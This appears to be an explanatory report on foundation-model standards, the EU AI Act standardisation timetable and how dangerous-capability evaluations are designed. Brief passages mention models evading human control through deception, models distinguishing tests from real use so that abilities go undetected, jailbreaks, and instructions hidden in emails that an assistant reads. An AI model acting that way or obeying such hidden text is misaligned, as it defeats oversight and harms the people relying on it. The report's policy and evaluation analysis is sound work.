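# Technical Standards and Best-Practice Guidelines for Foundation Models, and the Groundwork for Frontier Model Regulation

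## What standards and guidelines are, and why they might come before regulation

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many different tasks. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model". The most familiar kind is the large language model, which learns by predicting the next piece of text in huge collections of writing and computer code. Thousands of products can be built on one model, so a flaw or hazardous ability in it can appear in all of them. Governments and industry have responded partly with law and partly with voluntary technical standards and guidelines. A requirement that engineers have agreed on and tried out voluntarily can later become a legal duty. A legislature that acts before such requirements exist has few precise rules to put in its statute.

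### Models, roles and dangerous capabilities

Frontier models are the foundation models at or near the highest capability of their day. They may have dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause severe harm if someone misuses the model or if it acts outside its instructions. This usage owes much to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 authors from universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies. The paper refers to models that "could" have such capabilities because several of the precautions it proposes have to start before anyone has tested the finished model. Its examples include helping a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception. It treats a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases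 the risk compared with what people could do without it, so a model adds little if it repeats a weapon recipe that is already easy to find.

Narrow systems fall outside the definition even when they are dangerous. Researchers once used a drug-discovery system to search for highly toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates. Anderljung and colleagues thought targeted laws were better suited to such cases, since the maker of a single-purpose system can foresee the harm.

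If a company trains a language model, it is the developer. A software firm that buys access to the model and uses it to build a chat assistant for chemists is the deployer, and a university laboratory that subscribes to the assistant is a user, as are its staff. A developer that also sells its own chat product is a deployer too. Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, as when someone in the laboratory asks the assistant how to make a nerve agent. If the assistant gives a student the wrong quantity and a flask explodes, that is an accident and calls for other remedies.

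The developer can train the model to refuse, but it does not know who is asking. The deployer knows its customers, and only the laboratory knows which synthesis belongs to an approved project. This matters because the wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives the example of a question about how to synthesise a protein, where the same process could make a good material or a bad one. If the developer releases the trained parameters for download, making the model open-weight, the laboratory can run it alone, without the deployer's checks and most of the developer's.

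### Standards, guidelines, codes, company frameworks and laws

Several kinds of document can include a recommendation that someone test, before release, whether the chemists' model can help with chemical weapons, and how binding the recommendation is depends on the kind of document.

A best-practice guideline gives advice. It can list what a developer ought to consider without setting a test that the developer could fail. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released a second draft of such a guideline, and NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) presented its contents as voluntary best practices. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A code of practice turns such advice into commitments that companies take on by signing. Often,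 a public authority has convened the companies to write the code.

A company can also write the idea into its own frontier safety framework, a published policy that sets out the safeguards required at each level of capability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. A company can change its framework on its own. *Safety frameworks and standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared these documents with international risk-management standards and found both agreement and divergence.

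A technical standard, by contrast, is formally defined as a document that rests on consensus, has been approved by a recognised body, and serves "common and repeated use". Electropedia's entry *standard* (2013) takes this definition from a guide by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. For the chemists' model, a standard would be a test procedure that many organisations accepted and that a second tester could repeat. Standards are voluntary too, but their criteria can become binding if policymakers refer to them in regulation, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out. If a law requires the test, a developer that skips it faces a penalty.

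Official definitions do not separate these terms so neatly. Under the ISO and IEC definition, a standard may contain guidelines, and *Concepts, terms, definitions*, from the Croatian standards body HZN, uses "normative document" as a generic term for standards, codes of practice and regulations. The practical questions about any such document are who approved it, whether an outsider could check conformity, and what happens if someone ignores it. Approval by consensus shows that many organisations found the wording acceptable, but it takes separate evidence to show that following the document lowers risk.

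### Four kinds of standard

*Standards at a glance*, a British guide from the AI Standards Hub, sorts standards by purpose. The four types that matter most for safety are standards for terms, measurement, process and performance. Another type, interface standards, lets products work together. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union, instead separates standards for managing an organisation from those for assessing a single system or for checking the competence of auditors.

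The sample requirements below are illustrations with made-up numbers. "Shall" is the standards writer's word for something that anyone claiming to conform must do.

| Kind | What it settles | Sample requirement for a foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | What a word means | "Uplift" means the gain in a person's success at a stated task when that person has the model, compared with a person of similar training who has only a search engine. |
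| Measurement | How to obtain a number | The evaluator shall put 500 unpublished chemistry questions to the model with its safeguards off, shall allow ten attempts at each, and shall report the score with its margin of error. |
| Process | What an organisation does, when, and who answers for it | The developer shall repeat the measurement before each major update and every three months after release, and a named executive shall approve each release in writing. |
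| Performance | What result is good enough | With its safeguards on, the product shall withhold hazardous detail in 99 per cent of a fixed set of prohibited requests, including disguised ones, and shall refuse no more than 2 per cent of legitimate requests. |

The performance requirement can't be checked without an agreed way of measuring, and the measurement needs an agreed term. Measurement has the weakest scientific basis. Scale AI, working with CAISSI, released a chemistry test of 600 questions called DualChem in autumn 2026 and ran roughly 30 frontier models on it. According to FedScoop, the models got about half the questions right and the best got about 67 per cent. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Scale kept the questions private because models learn tests that circulate widely. The score is still only a proxy for uplift,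 because it counts correct answers and does not measure how much further a novice gets with them.

Standards bodies started with the easier work. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* found in 2024 that they had worked mainly on terminology and had begun to address processes, with more left to do on measurement and performance. The drawback of this order is that a developer can follow a process standard fully and still rely on a test that misses the hazard it is meant to detect.

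### Voluntary first, binding later

The two-stage idea is to agree on and test practices while they are voluntary, then make the proven ones compulsory for the most capable models. In the route Anderljung and colleagues described, developers pilot a practice with academics and civil society, the practice becomes a national and then an international standard, and the standard eventually supplies the content of a legal requirement. For example, one developer might find that the three-monthly retest in the table catches abilities that appeared only after customers connected the model to laboratory software. Other developers could then copy the retest, a standards committee could settle what it must include, and a statute could require it only of frontier developers.

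The argument for delaying regulation is that early rules can lock in bad methods. In 2023 there was no comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and Anderljung and colleagues feared that premature rules would become hard to change or would burden research that makes models safer. But models keep advancing during a long delay. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

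One weakness of the scheme is that it sets no end to the voluntary stage, so a company that dislikes regulation can always point to an unfinished standard. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) saw significant ambiguity about what should be standardised for advanced AI, when, and by whom. "Proven" also needs a definition. At the least, a second tester should be able to repeat the practice, more than one developer should be able to carry it out, and some evidence should show that it reduces risk. By that definition, the case for waiting is strongest for measurement and performance requirements, where a poor test could become law, and much weaker for duties to report incidents or disclose basic facts, which need little new science. Anderljung and colleagues made a similar distinction, suggesting that governments could encourage standards and consider more visibility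 for regulators right away, and keep stricter tools for later.

### The case made in 2023

Much AI regulation is based on the setting in which people use a system, such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues argued that this approach would miss some of the most serious risks, because three features make frontier models hard to regulate.

They named the first the unexpected capabilities problem. Overall performance improves smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular abilities can improve abruptly. Modular arithmetic and answering questions in Persian both seemed to emerge suddenly as language models grew, though researchers dispute how to interpret such jumps. Abilities also grow after release, when customers train the model further on their own data, connect it to tools or find better ways of instructing it. Bengio and colleagues report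 that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go undetected in testing.

The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot specify exactly what they want a model to do, or guarantee that the model will do it. Users find wordings that get past its refusals ("jailbreaks"), and attackers hide instructions in material the model reads, such as an email that reaches an automated assistant.

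Models also proliferate through open release, theft and imitation. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the parameters of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Imitation can take longer. Outsiders needed about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. The white paper cautions that its examples are not necessarily typical.

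If all this is right, rules that apply only when a model is used come too late, and regulation also has to cover development, release and the period after release. The paper acknowledged that no model then in use appeared to have capabilities as dangerous as those it described. Bengio and colleagues report that by 2025 several companies were releasing models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. An inconclusive test is weaker evidence of danger than a demonstrated capability, but the paper had chosen the word "could" to cover this situation.

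They proposed three building blocks for a regime:

- a standing process, open to researchers, civil society and consumer representatives as well as companies, that writes safety standards and keeps revising them;
- visibility for regulators, through disclosure and reporting duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers;
- mechanisms for compliance, from voluntary certification to a supervisory authority that can impose fines and, for the highest risks only, licensing.

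Parts of each block now exist in law, for instance in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53.

The white paper proposed four practices as a first set of safety standards. Developers should assess risk by testing for dangerous capabilities and controllability, which is how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends. They should give outside experts enough access and time to examine the model. They should follow a fixed protocol that bases release on the assessed risk, and they should repeat the assessment as new information arrives, perhaps in a lighter form every three months.

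The protocol has four levels. A chatbot that answers school biology questions needs no extra restriction. An assistant that digests the scientific literature as well as a person does needs close monitoring over a period such as 12 months if no severe risk has been found but real uncertainty remains. One that helps to design vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them, needs identity checks on customers and limits on further training. The developer should not release a model that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture, and should consider deleting it.

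The paper added stricter practices for frontier models alone, including avoiding large jumps in capability from one model to the next and securing models against theft. It cited a survey in which 98 per cent of 51 experts agreed that leading laboratories should carry out risk assessments and dangerous-capability tests before deployment. Such broad agreement helps a standards committee, but it does not measure how much either practice reduces harm.

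The proposal also assumes that frontier training will stay so expensive that the rules would affect only a handful of rich companies. If millions of people could train such models, according to the white paper, more of the effort might have to go into regulating use and defending against attacks. Some of the paper's co-authors worked for three such companies, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager acknowledged this in a summary, also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, and called suspicion of bias towards those firms healthy. That suspicion applies most to licensing, which could entrench the companies that hold the licences, a danger the white paper lists. It applies less to outside scrutiny and reporting, because these take away some of the companies' control over information.

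As of December 2026, the EU has binding rules for general-purpose models and several US states have laws on frontier models, but US federal arrangements are voluntary. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes the states as moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still being revised in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers takes over in January.

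## How standards are written, who writes them and how long they take

International standards for AI come mainly from SC 42, a subcommittee that ISO and IEC run together. Its members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution. They vote on the standards and nominate the experts who write them. These experts work on their employers' time or their own. Europe has a parallel committee, JTC 21, whose standards can gain legal effect under the EU AI Act.

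### One standard from proposal to publication

Suppose a national body wants an international standard for measuring how much a model helps a novice make a toxic chemical. Its experts can begin with a preliminary item, which carries no commitment. Under the current rules, it is automatically cancelled if it has not become a proposal within 24 months, according to extracts circulated by the Japanese standards bodies JISC/JSA (2026).

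The proposal then goes to a 12-week ballot, which the committee chair can shorten to eight weeks. Under ISO's guide to voting, a simple majority of the participating members must approve the project, and at least five must actively support it and name experts for it. The second condition can be the harder one to meet for a subject like chemical uplift, because few countries have people who have tested for it.

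A working group writes the first draft. At this stage, experts would argue about who counts as a novice, what the comparison group may use and how many attempts the model gets. The committee comments on the draft and the group revises it until there is consensus, which means that no important interested party maintains a serious objection. National bodies then vote on a Draft International Standard, which needs approval from 75 per cent of those voting, according to a bulletin from ISO (2026). ISO and IEC have up to 12 weeks to circulate the final text for a last vote, which lasts six weeks. After publication, the members periodically review the standard and confirm, revise or withdraw it.

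All of this has been in a single rulebook since 5 October 2026. Rossi (2026) told committees in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* that this rulebook would replace the separate supplements of ISO, IEC and their joint technical committee, to which SC 42 belongs. One of the changes, as summarised by Hamaoka (濱岡, 2026), a member of the team that maintains the rules, requires projects to reach the approval stage within 36 months.

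### The European and American routes

CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standards organisations, set up JTC 21 in June 2021. Its procedure resembles the international one, except that the European Commission is involved at the start and the end. A harmonised standard starts with a formal request from the Commission. When the committee finishes a draft, the national members open it to a public enquiry in which anyone interested can comment. The members then hold a formal vote, and the standard is ratified. The Commission assesses the text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Compliance with the standard brings a presumption of conformity only from that point.

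The European Commission described its role in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21, but they do not vote or draft. For the final assessment, the Commission uses a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, which requires, among other things, reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

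In the United States, NIST can publish guidance without a ballot of national bodies. It releases a draft, takes public comments, revises the text and publishes again. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017, updated September 2026) lists research, testing and the development of guidelines and standards as parts of one programme, so the people who write a guideline can work beside the people who run tests. NIST published the second draft of its guideline on misuse risk about six months after the first. The drawback of this speed is that NIST decides what to do with the comments, and nobody else has to agree to the result.

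NIST's "zero drafts" project, which began in 2025, combines the two methods. Staff collect views on a topic, such as how to document a model or test an AI system, then write a preliminary text and offer it to a standards body as a starting point. This can save a working group months of initial drafting, but the text must still go through comments, votes and argument over the contested parts.

### The European timetable

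The AI Act provides the best available measure of how long standard-setting takes when a law depends on it. Most of the dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) is the source for the measures of October 2025.

| Date | What happened |
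|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025. |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act. |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline. |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and allows until August. |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline. |
| October 2025 | Their technical boards adopt exceptional measures, with the last quarter of 2026 as the target. |
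| May 2026 | Parliament and Council adopt a law that postpones the high-risk duties. |
| October 2026 | The first standard appears, EN 18286 on quality management. |

The Commission had allowed 23 months for the standards. The first took 41 months, and the others were still in development in October 2026. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), from the law firm Arthur Cox, reported at the start of December that the Commission had cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal, the first such reference for the AI Act.

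The amending law moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also gave systems built into regulated products an extra year, until 2 August 2028. An analysis published by Mondaq (2026) attributes the delay to the missing standards and to several member states being slow to name the authorities and testing bodies that the law needs. Finishing the standards on time would therefore not have been enough to keep the original dates.

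It is harder to say why the committee fell so far behind. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) points to features of the technology. AI systems behave partly at random, they depend on their data, and methods for evaluating them are immature. The legal text was also still changing, since the request preceded the Act by more than a year. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found requirements at the wrong level of detail and unclear relations between standards, which are problems of drafting more than of science. The committee also could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, because the Commission found that it is based on a different idea of risk.

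In the end, CEN and CENELEC asked a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. A month later, at a committee meeting in Copenhagen, the Commission was still pressing for standards that CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* called long overdue.

All these texts concern high-risk systems. According to the Parliament's research service, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. Experts may do preparatory work, but no draft can become a harmonised standard without a request. The Commission points developers to its code of practice instead. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the amending law did not change them.

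If the Commission asked for a standard on general-purpose models in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first text would appear in June 2030. This forecast is weak because it rests on one case. A committee with some experience may work faster, but a standard for testing dangerous capabilities would be harder to write than EN 18286, which is a process standard.

### Who sits on the committee

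Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a report from a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 participants in JTC 21. Euronews (2025) reported that 54 of them came from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55 per cent. Microsoft and IBM had four people each, Google at least three and Amazon two. Civil society made up 9 per cent and academics 16 per cent.

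The Commission, however, told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts in a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. Neither count is strong. ITU puts the committee at more than 300 experts, so the Observatory had identified fewer than half. The questionnaire results are on a closed platform, and some of the "independents" may be the kind of consultants that the Observatory grouped with business.

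Outsiders cannot establish who takes part. According to the Commission, the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The committee's code of conduct also forbids participants to disclose others' identity or affiliation without consent. European Commission (2025) officials told the Observatory that inclusiveness was a priority, but a year later the Commission still had no official figures on participation.

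National bodies cast the final vote on a standard, so the number of people a group sends matters more during drafting, when those who attend every week shape the text. Most of the experts consulted for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) described the barriers to civil society as prohibitive, starting with the time required. The EU pays four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment in all standards work, not only AI. The consumer association receives about €1.37 million a year on average and the trade unions €366,000. The funding has made some difference, since the consumer association has experts in all the working groups, but the environmental coalition mostly observes. A small-business organisation chairs the group that produced EN 18286, so it is too simple to say that large technology companies write the rules.

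The Commission defends the companies' role by arguing that turning legal requirements into specifications takes people who know how the systems are built, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. The Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude every provider of AI systems. The argument for involving companies is even stronger for frontier models, because a few developers have much of the practical experience with dangerous-capability tests and safeguards.

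This is a reason to let companies in, but it doesn't justify hiding who they are, because publishing affiliations would exclude nobody. It also covers only the technical questions. A performance requirement might, for example, limit both the hazardous answers a chemistry assistant gives and the legitimate requests it refuses. Engineers can say whether a product meets those limits, but how many honest chemists to inconvenience in order to stop one poisoner is a political choice, over which engineers have no special authority. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposed a legal limit on what standards can decide, which would keep the definition of ethical values and fundamental rights out of them altogether. The answer would then have to come from elsewhere, and the Ada Lovelace Institute expected neither the AI Act nor its standards to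 provide it.

### Who can read the text

The trade unions' bulletin on the committee, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), warns readers that every ongoing project is confidential and refers them to their national standards body for details. Some of this confidentiality protects the standards bodies' income, because they hold the copyright in their texts and sell them.

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have weakened that position. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a case about a building material, the court treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor how such standards are made. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that two organisations had requested from the Commission, because people should have free access to the law that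 applies to them.

The Commission reads the second judgment narrowly. A standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, so in the Commission's view the right of access begins only then and does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. The Commission added that releasing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. On this reading, the public gains a right to the text when it is hardest to change. People can see a draft earlier, during the public enquiry, but only after the committee has finished it.

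After a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025. An early concern was that the committee shares minutes and lists of participants only among the participants themselves. In April 2026, Anjinho (2026), the Ombudswoman, asked for a meeting on whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies. On 27 November, she asked the Commission to ensure that the organisations writing these standards work more transparently (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission, but the request matters for general-purpose models because no committee has started on their harmonised standards and the Commission could include openness conditions in its first request for them.

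### Early standards or late ones

People who want to postpone standards for frontier models reason roughly as follows:

1. Evaluators do not yet have reliable ways to measure many of the risks.
2. Once a standard exists, companies and auditors build their work around its method, and changing it takes another round of drafting and voting.
3. A weak test with official standing does more harm than having no standard, because people trust the result.

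The first premise has good support. James Davenport, the mathematician who leads JTC 21's working group on data and bias, outlined a draft in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* and wrote "help welcomed" beside the clause on measures of bias. Researchers have studied bias for much longer than they have studied whether a chatbot helps someone make a weapon. The second premise follows from the procedures, though how far it holds depends on how quickly a body can revise its standards.

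The third is the weakest. Some of its support comes from Australia, where the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, held that new and untested guardrails would add more uncertainty than they removed. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, recounts how the government then dropped its plan for mandatory guardrails. But that plan concerned legal duties, whereas a developer can abandon a voluntary test that turns out to be useless. Without a common test, each developer will use its own, which may be no better and which outsiders can't compare with anyone else's. Yoo himself wants standards, partly because they make clear which of the many firms behind an AI product is responsible for what.

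The argument for starting now runs like this:

1. A standard takes years to write.
2. Legislators act when events press them to, whether or not a committee is ready.
3. If no tested text exists by then, they must postpone the duties or settle technical details themselves.
4. Methods mature through shared use, so waiting does not by itself produce better ones.

Europe's experience supports the first two premises, and the postponement of the high-risk duties is an example of the third. But the general-purpose duties count against it, because they took effect on time with a code of practice and no standard. A legislature therefore has at least one option beyond those in the argument, although a code does not give those who follow it the same legal protection as a standard. The fourth premise is plausible but has little direct evidence behind it. The Commission says its review of the unfinished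 drafts exposed gaps and clarified its expectations for the experts, which is a modest example of learning from an imperfect text.

The European case also shows the limits of starting early. The Commission asked for standards before the Act was final and still did not get them in time. An early start gives a committee more time, but the committee still can't standardize a method of measurement that nobody has invented.

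Both sides could accept an early draft that developers try out and report on. They disagree once a law cites the text, and how much they have to fear from the citation depends on how easily the text can be changed afterwards. Three remedies are supposed to make changing it easier.

A standard, or the legal reference to it, could expire after two years unless someone renews it. This would prevent a bad test from surviving through neglect. But if the replacement took 41 months, as EN 18286 did, there would be no standard in force for 17 months. To avoid that gap, the old version would have to stay valid until the new one arrived, or a public authority would have to issue interim rules. If the old version stayed valid, the expiry date would only force a review, which is useful but would not remove a harmful text quickly. Quick removal would require someone to have the power to suspend an individual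 test immediately.

The ISO rules leave limited room for quick revision. After the experts have agreed on new wording, the national bodies must have time to comment and vote, and the final vote alone takes six weeks. A European standard then needs a new assessment by the Commission. A standard could avoid some of this delay by leaving out the test questions and requiring developers to use the current edition of a test set that a public evaluator maintains. The evaluator could then replace leaked or outdated questions without a ballot.

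Faster drafting makes it harder to take part, though. When CEN and CENELEC hurried their late drafts, they gave the work to a small group of people who were already active and had the most time to give. An organisation that can spare one expert for a few days a month will miss more of a fast process than of a slow one.

The Australian Productivity Commission recommended regulating outcomes where possible, because rules about a particular technology soon go out of date. For example, a rule could say that a released model must not significantly raise a novice's chance of making a chemical weapon, and it would still apply when the tests for that risk changed. But someone has to decide whether a given model complies, and if the rule states only the outcome, two honest evaluators could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Such a rule would also fail the Commission's checklist, which requires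 reproducible tests. Leaving immature measurement methods to evaluators instead of writing them into the standard makes the methods easier to correct but harder for the public to see.

That trade-off may be worth making for tests of dangerous capabilities if the evaluator publishes its methods in enough detail for another laboratory to check them and can keep the hazardous questions private.

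## Standards for testing dangerous capabilities

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Separate tests measure how well filters and refusals keep people from using that ability. A standard can set how a capability evaluation is run, even if a public evaluator holds the questions and replaces them when they leak. It would have to specify the threat scenario, the tasks, the model version, the effort made to bring out the model's full ability, the comparison with people who lack the model, the result that triggers action, and the contents of the report. A developer who can make these choices after seeing the scores has a lot of freedom to make a hazardous model look harmless.

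### From the threat scenario to a score

A threat scenario describes a person, a goal and the means available. For the chemists' model, the scenario might be one person with a year of university chemistry, a few thousand euros and three months, who wants to make a small amount of a toxic chemical. A scenario about a trained chemist would need different tasks, because a chemist can spot a wrong answer that would mislead a novice. The scenario also limits the conclusions that the result can support. If it covers only lone amateurs, a low score is no evidence about what a state laboratory could do with the same model.

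The tasks should represent the points where this person would get stuck, such as choosing a method, carrying it out and noticing that a step has failed. The most detailed official advice on this is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The guidance recommends that evaluators write down whether a set of questions measures the ability itself, is only related to it, or predicts some real outcome. It also warns that evaluators who use automatic marking may be tempted to test whatever a machine can mark. They should compare the automatic marks with human judgments on a sample of answers.

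The evaluator also has to record which version of the model was tested. A capability test needs the safeguards off, because a refusal hides what the model can do, and users may later find a way around it. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards for this purpose, and that the centre had done more than 40 evaluations in total by May 2026. The evaluator has to record the cloud provider as well as the version number, because one provider may run a model in a compressed form that makes it less capable than the same model elsewhere.

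Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability. Evaluators try different instructions, let the model reason for longer or allow more attempts, and a model that fails under its default settings may succeed after a week of such work. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting the instructions to raise the score on one set of questions may only have fitted the instructions to those questions. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using two to five questions for exploring, 70 to 80 per cent of the set for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent, which the evaluator should not look at beforehand, for the final score. Of the 500 chemistry questions in the sample measurement requirement, perhaps 125 would be kept for the final score.

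A standard also has to specify how much testing effort is enough. The natural minimum is the effort the person in the scenario could make, plus some allowance for tricks that users discover after release. This amount can't be exact, but a standard can require evaluators to state their budget in hours and computing power and to record the settings that did not work.

### Comparing people with and without the model

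A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what is already available. To measure it, an evaluator needs to know how well people in the threat scenario would do without the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

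The participants received no biology training beyond laboratory safety. They were given goals, such as keeping human cells alive through three rounds of growth, and had to find the methods themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy.

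Four people in the group with language models succeeded (5.2 per cent), against five with the internet only (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be chance. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. Its clearest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, but this gap narrowly missed the usual test of significance. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a fall of about a quarter in novices' success to more than a doubling.

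The trial was too small to answer its main question. Its planners had assumed that 18.8 per cent of participants would succeed without language models and 40.4 per cent with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help. The upper limit of 2.62 is more useful because it is evidence against a very large effect on a typical task. However, the researchers chose that analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

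The models fell short partly because they often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and 40 per cent of those with language models never uploaded an image. Better models could eliminate the errors, and more practised users could make use of images. The participants used models from the generation of Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available in the sixth week. The researchers caution against treating their result as a worst case for frontier models, and for the models of December 2026 the trial is more useful as a design to repeat than as an estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. It had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their plan in advance and assessed the results without knowing who had used a model,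 which leaves less room for bias.

The internet-only group shows why measuring marginal risk requires a baseline. Four novices with chatbots completed the core steps of making a virus, which sounds alarming on its own, but so did five in the internet-only group.

Choosing a baseline becomes harder once other models are available. Suppose 5 per cent of novices succeed with the internet alone, and each new model raises the success rate by a fifth over the best model already on the market. Each developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet after five releases the success rate would be 12.4 per cent, about two and a half times the original rate. A standard could keep this rise from going unreported by requiring two comparisons. Comparing the new model's users with people who have no language model would show how much AI has added in total. Comparing them with people who have today's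 freely available models would show how much risk withholding the new model could still avoid.

### The result that triggers action

Testing for dangerous capabilities improves safety only if someone has decided in advance which scores will trigger which actions. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, treat setting such thresholds as a minimum expectation for developers, along with tracking serious risks that nobody can yet measure. They cite NIST's general framework for AI risk, under which developers should stop development and deployment when catastrophic risks are present until they can manage those risks.

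A threshold also needs a rule for uncertain results. For example, a developer might promise extra safeguards if its model doubles a novice's success on a typical task. If the safeguards apply only once a test demonstrates the doubling, the pooled estimate from the laboratory trial would not trigger them. It would trigger them if they apply unless a test rules out the doubling, because the interval extends to 2.62. The second rule is safer and gives developers a reason to fund larger trials, but it would impose safeguards on some harmless models when trials are small. Statisticians can calculate how often each rule would err, but deciding which error is worse is a political choice.

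Sample size matters even when a model never succeeds. Suppose an evaluator runs *n* independent trials and the model fails them all. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of this outcome is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. After 30 failures in a row, the true success rate could therefore still be as high as about 10 per cent, and after 300 it could be as high as 1 per cent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 trials without a success. One success among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent. The 125 chemistry questions kept for the final score would give a bound of 2.4 per cent at best, so careful elicitation loosens the bound.

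The bound covers less than it seems to:

- It assumes independent trials. Ten attempts at each of 30 questions make 300 runs, but if the model can't do a question once, it will probably fail the other nine times too.
- It applies to tasks like those in the test. In separate work on statistics, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and Executive Gov, a trade publication, notes that the two can differ and need different calculations.
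- It is a bound for one attempt. Someone who can try 100 times, with a 1 per cent chance each time, has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.
- It depends on the elicitation. Three hundred failures with poor instructions say little about what a more skilled user would get.

The calculation also does not measure marginal risk, because it has no comparison group. Comparing two groups usually takes more people than bounding one group's success rate, particularly when success is rare in both.

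### What to report

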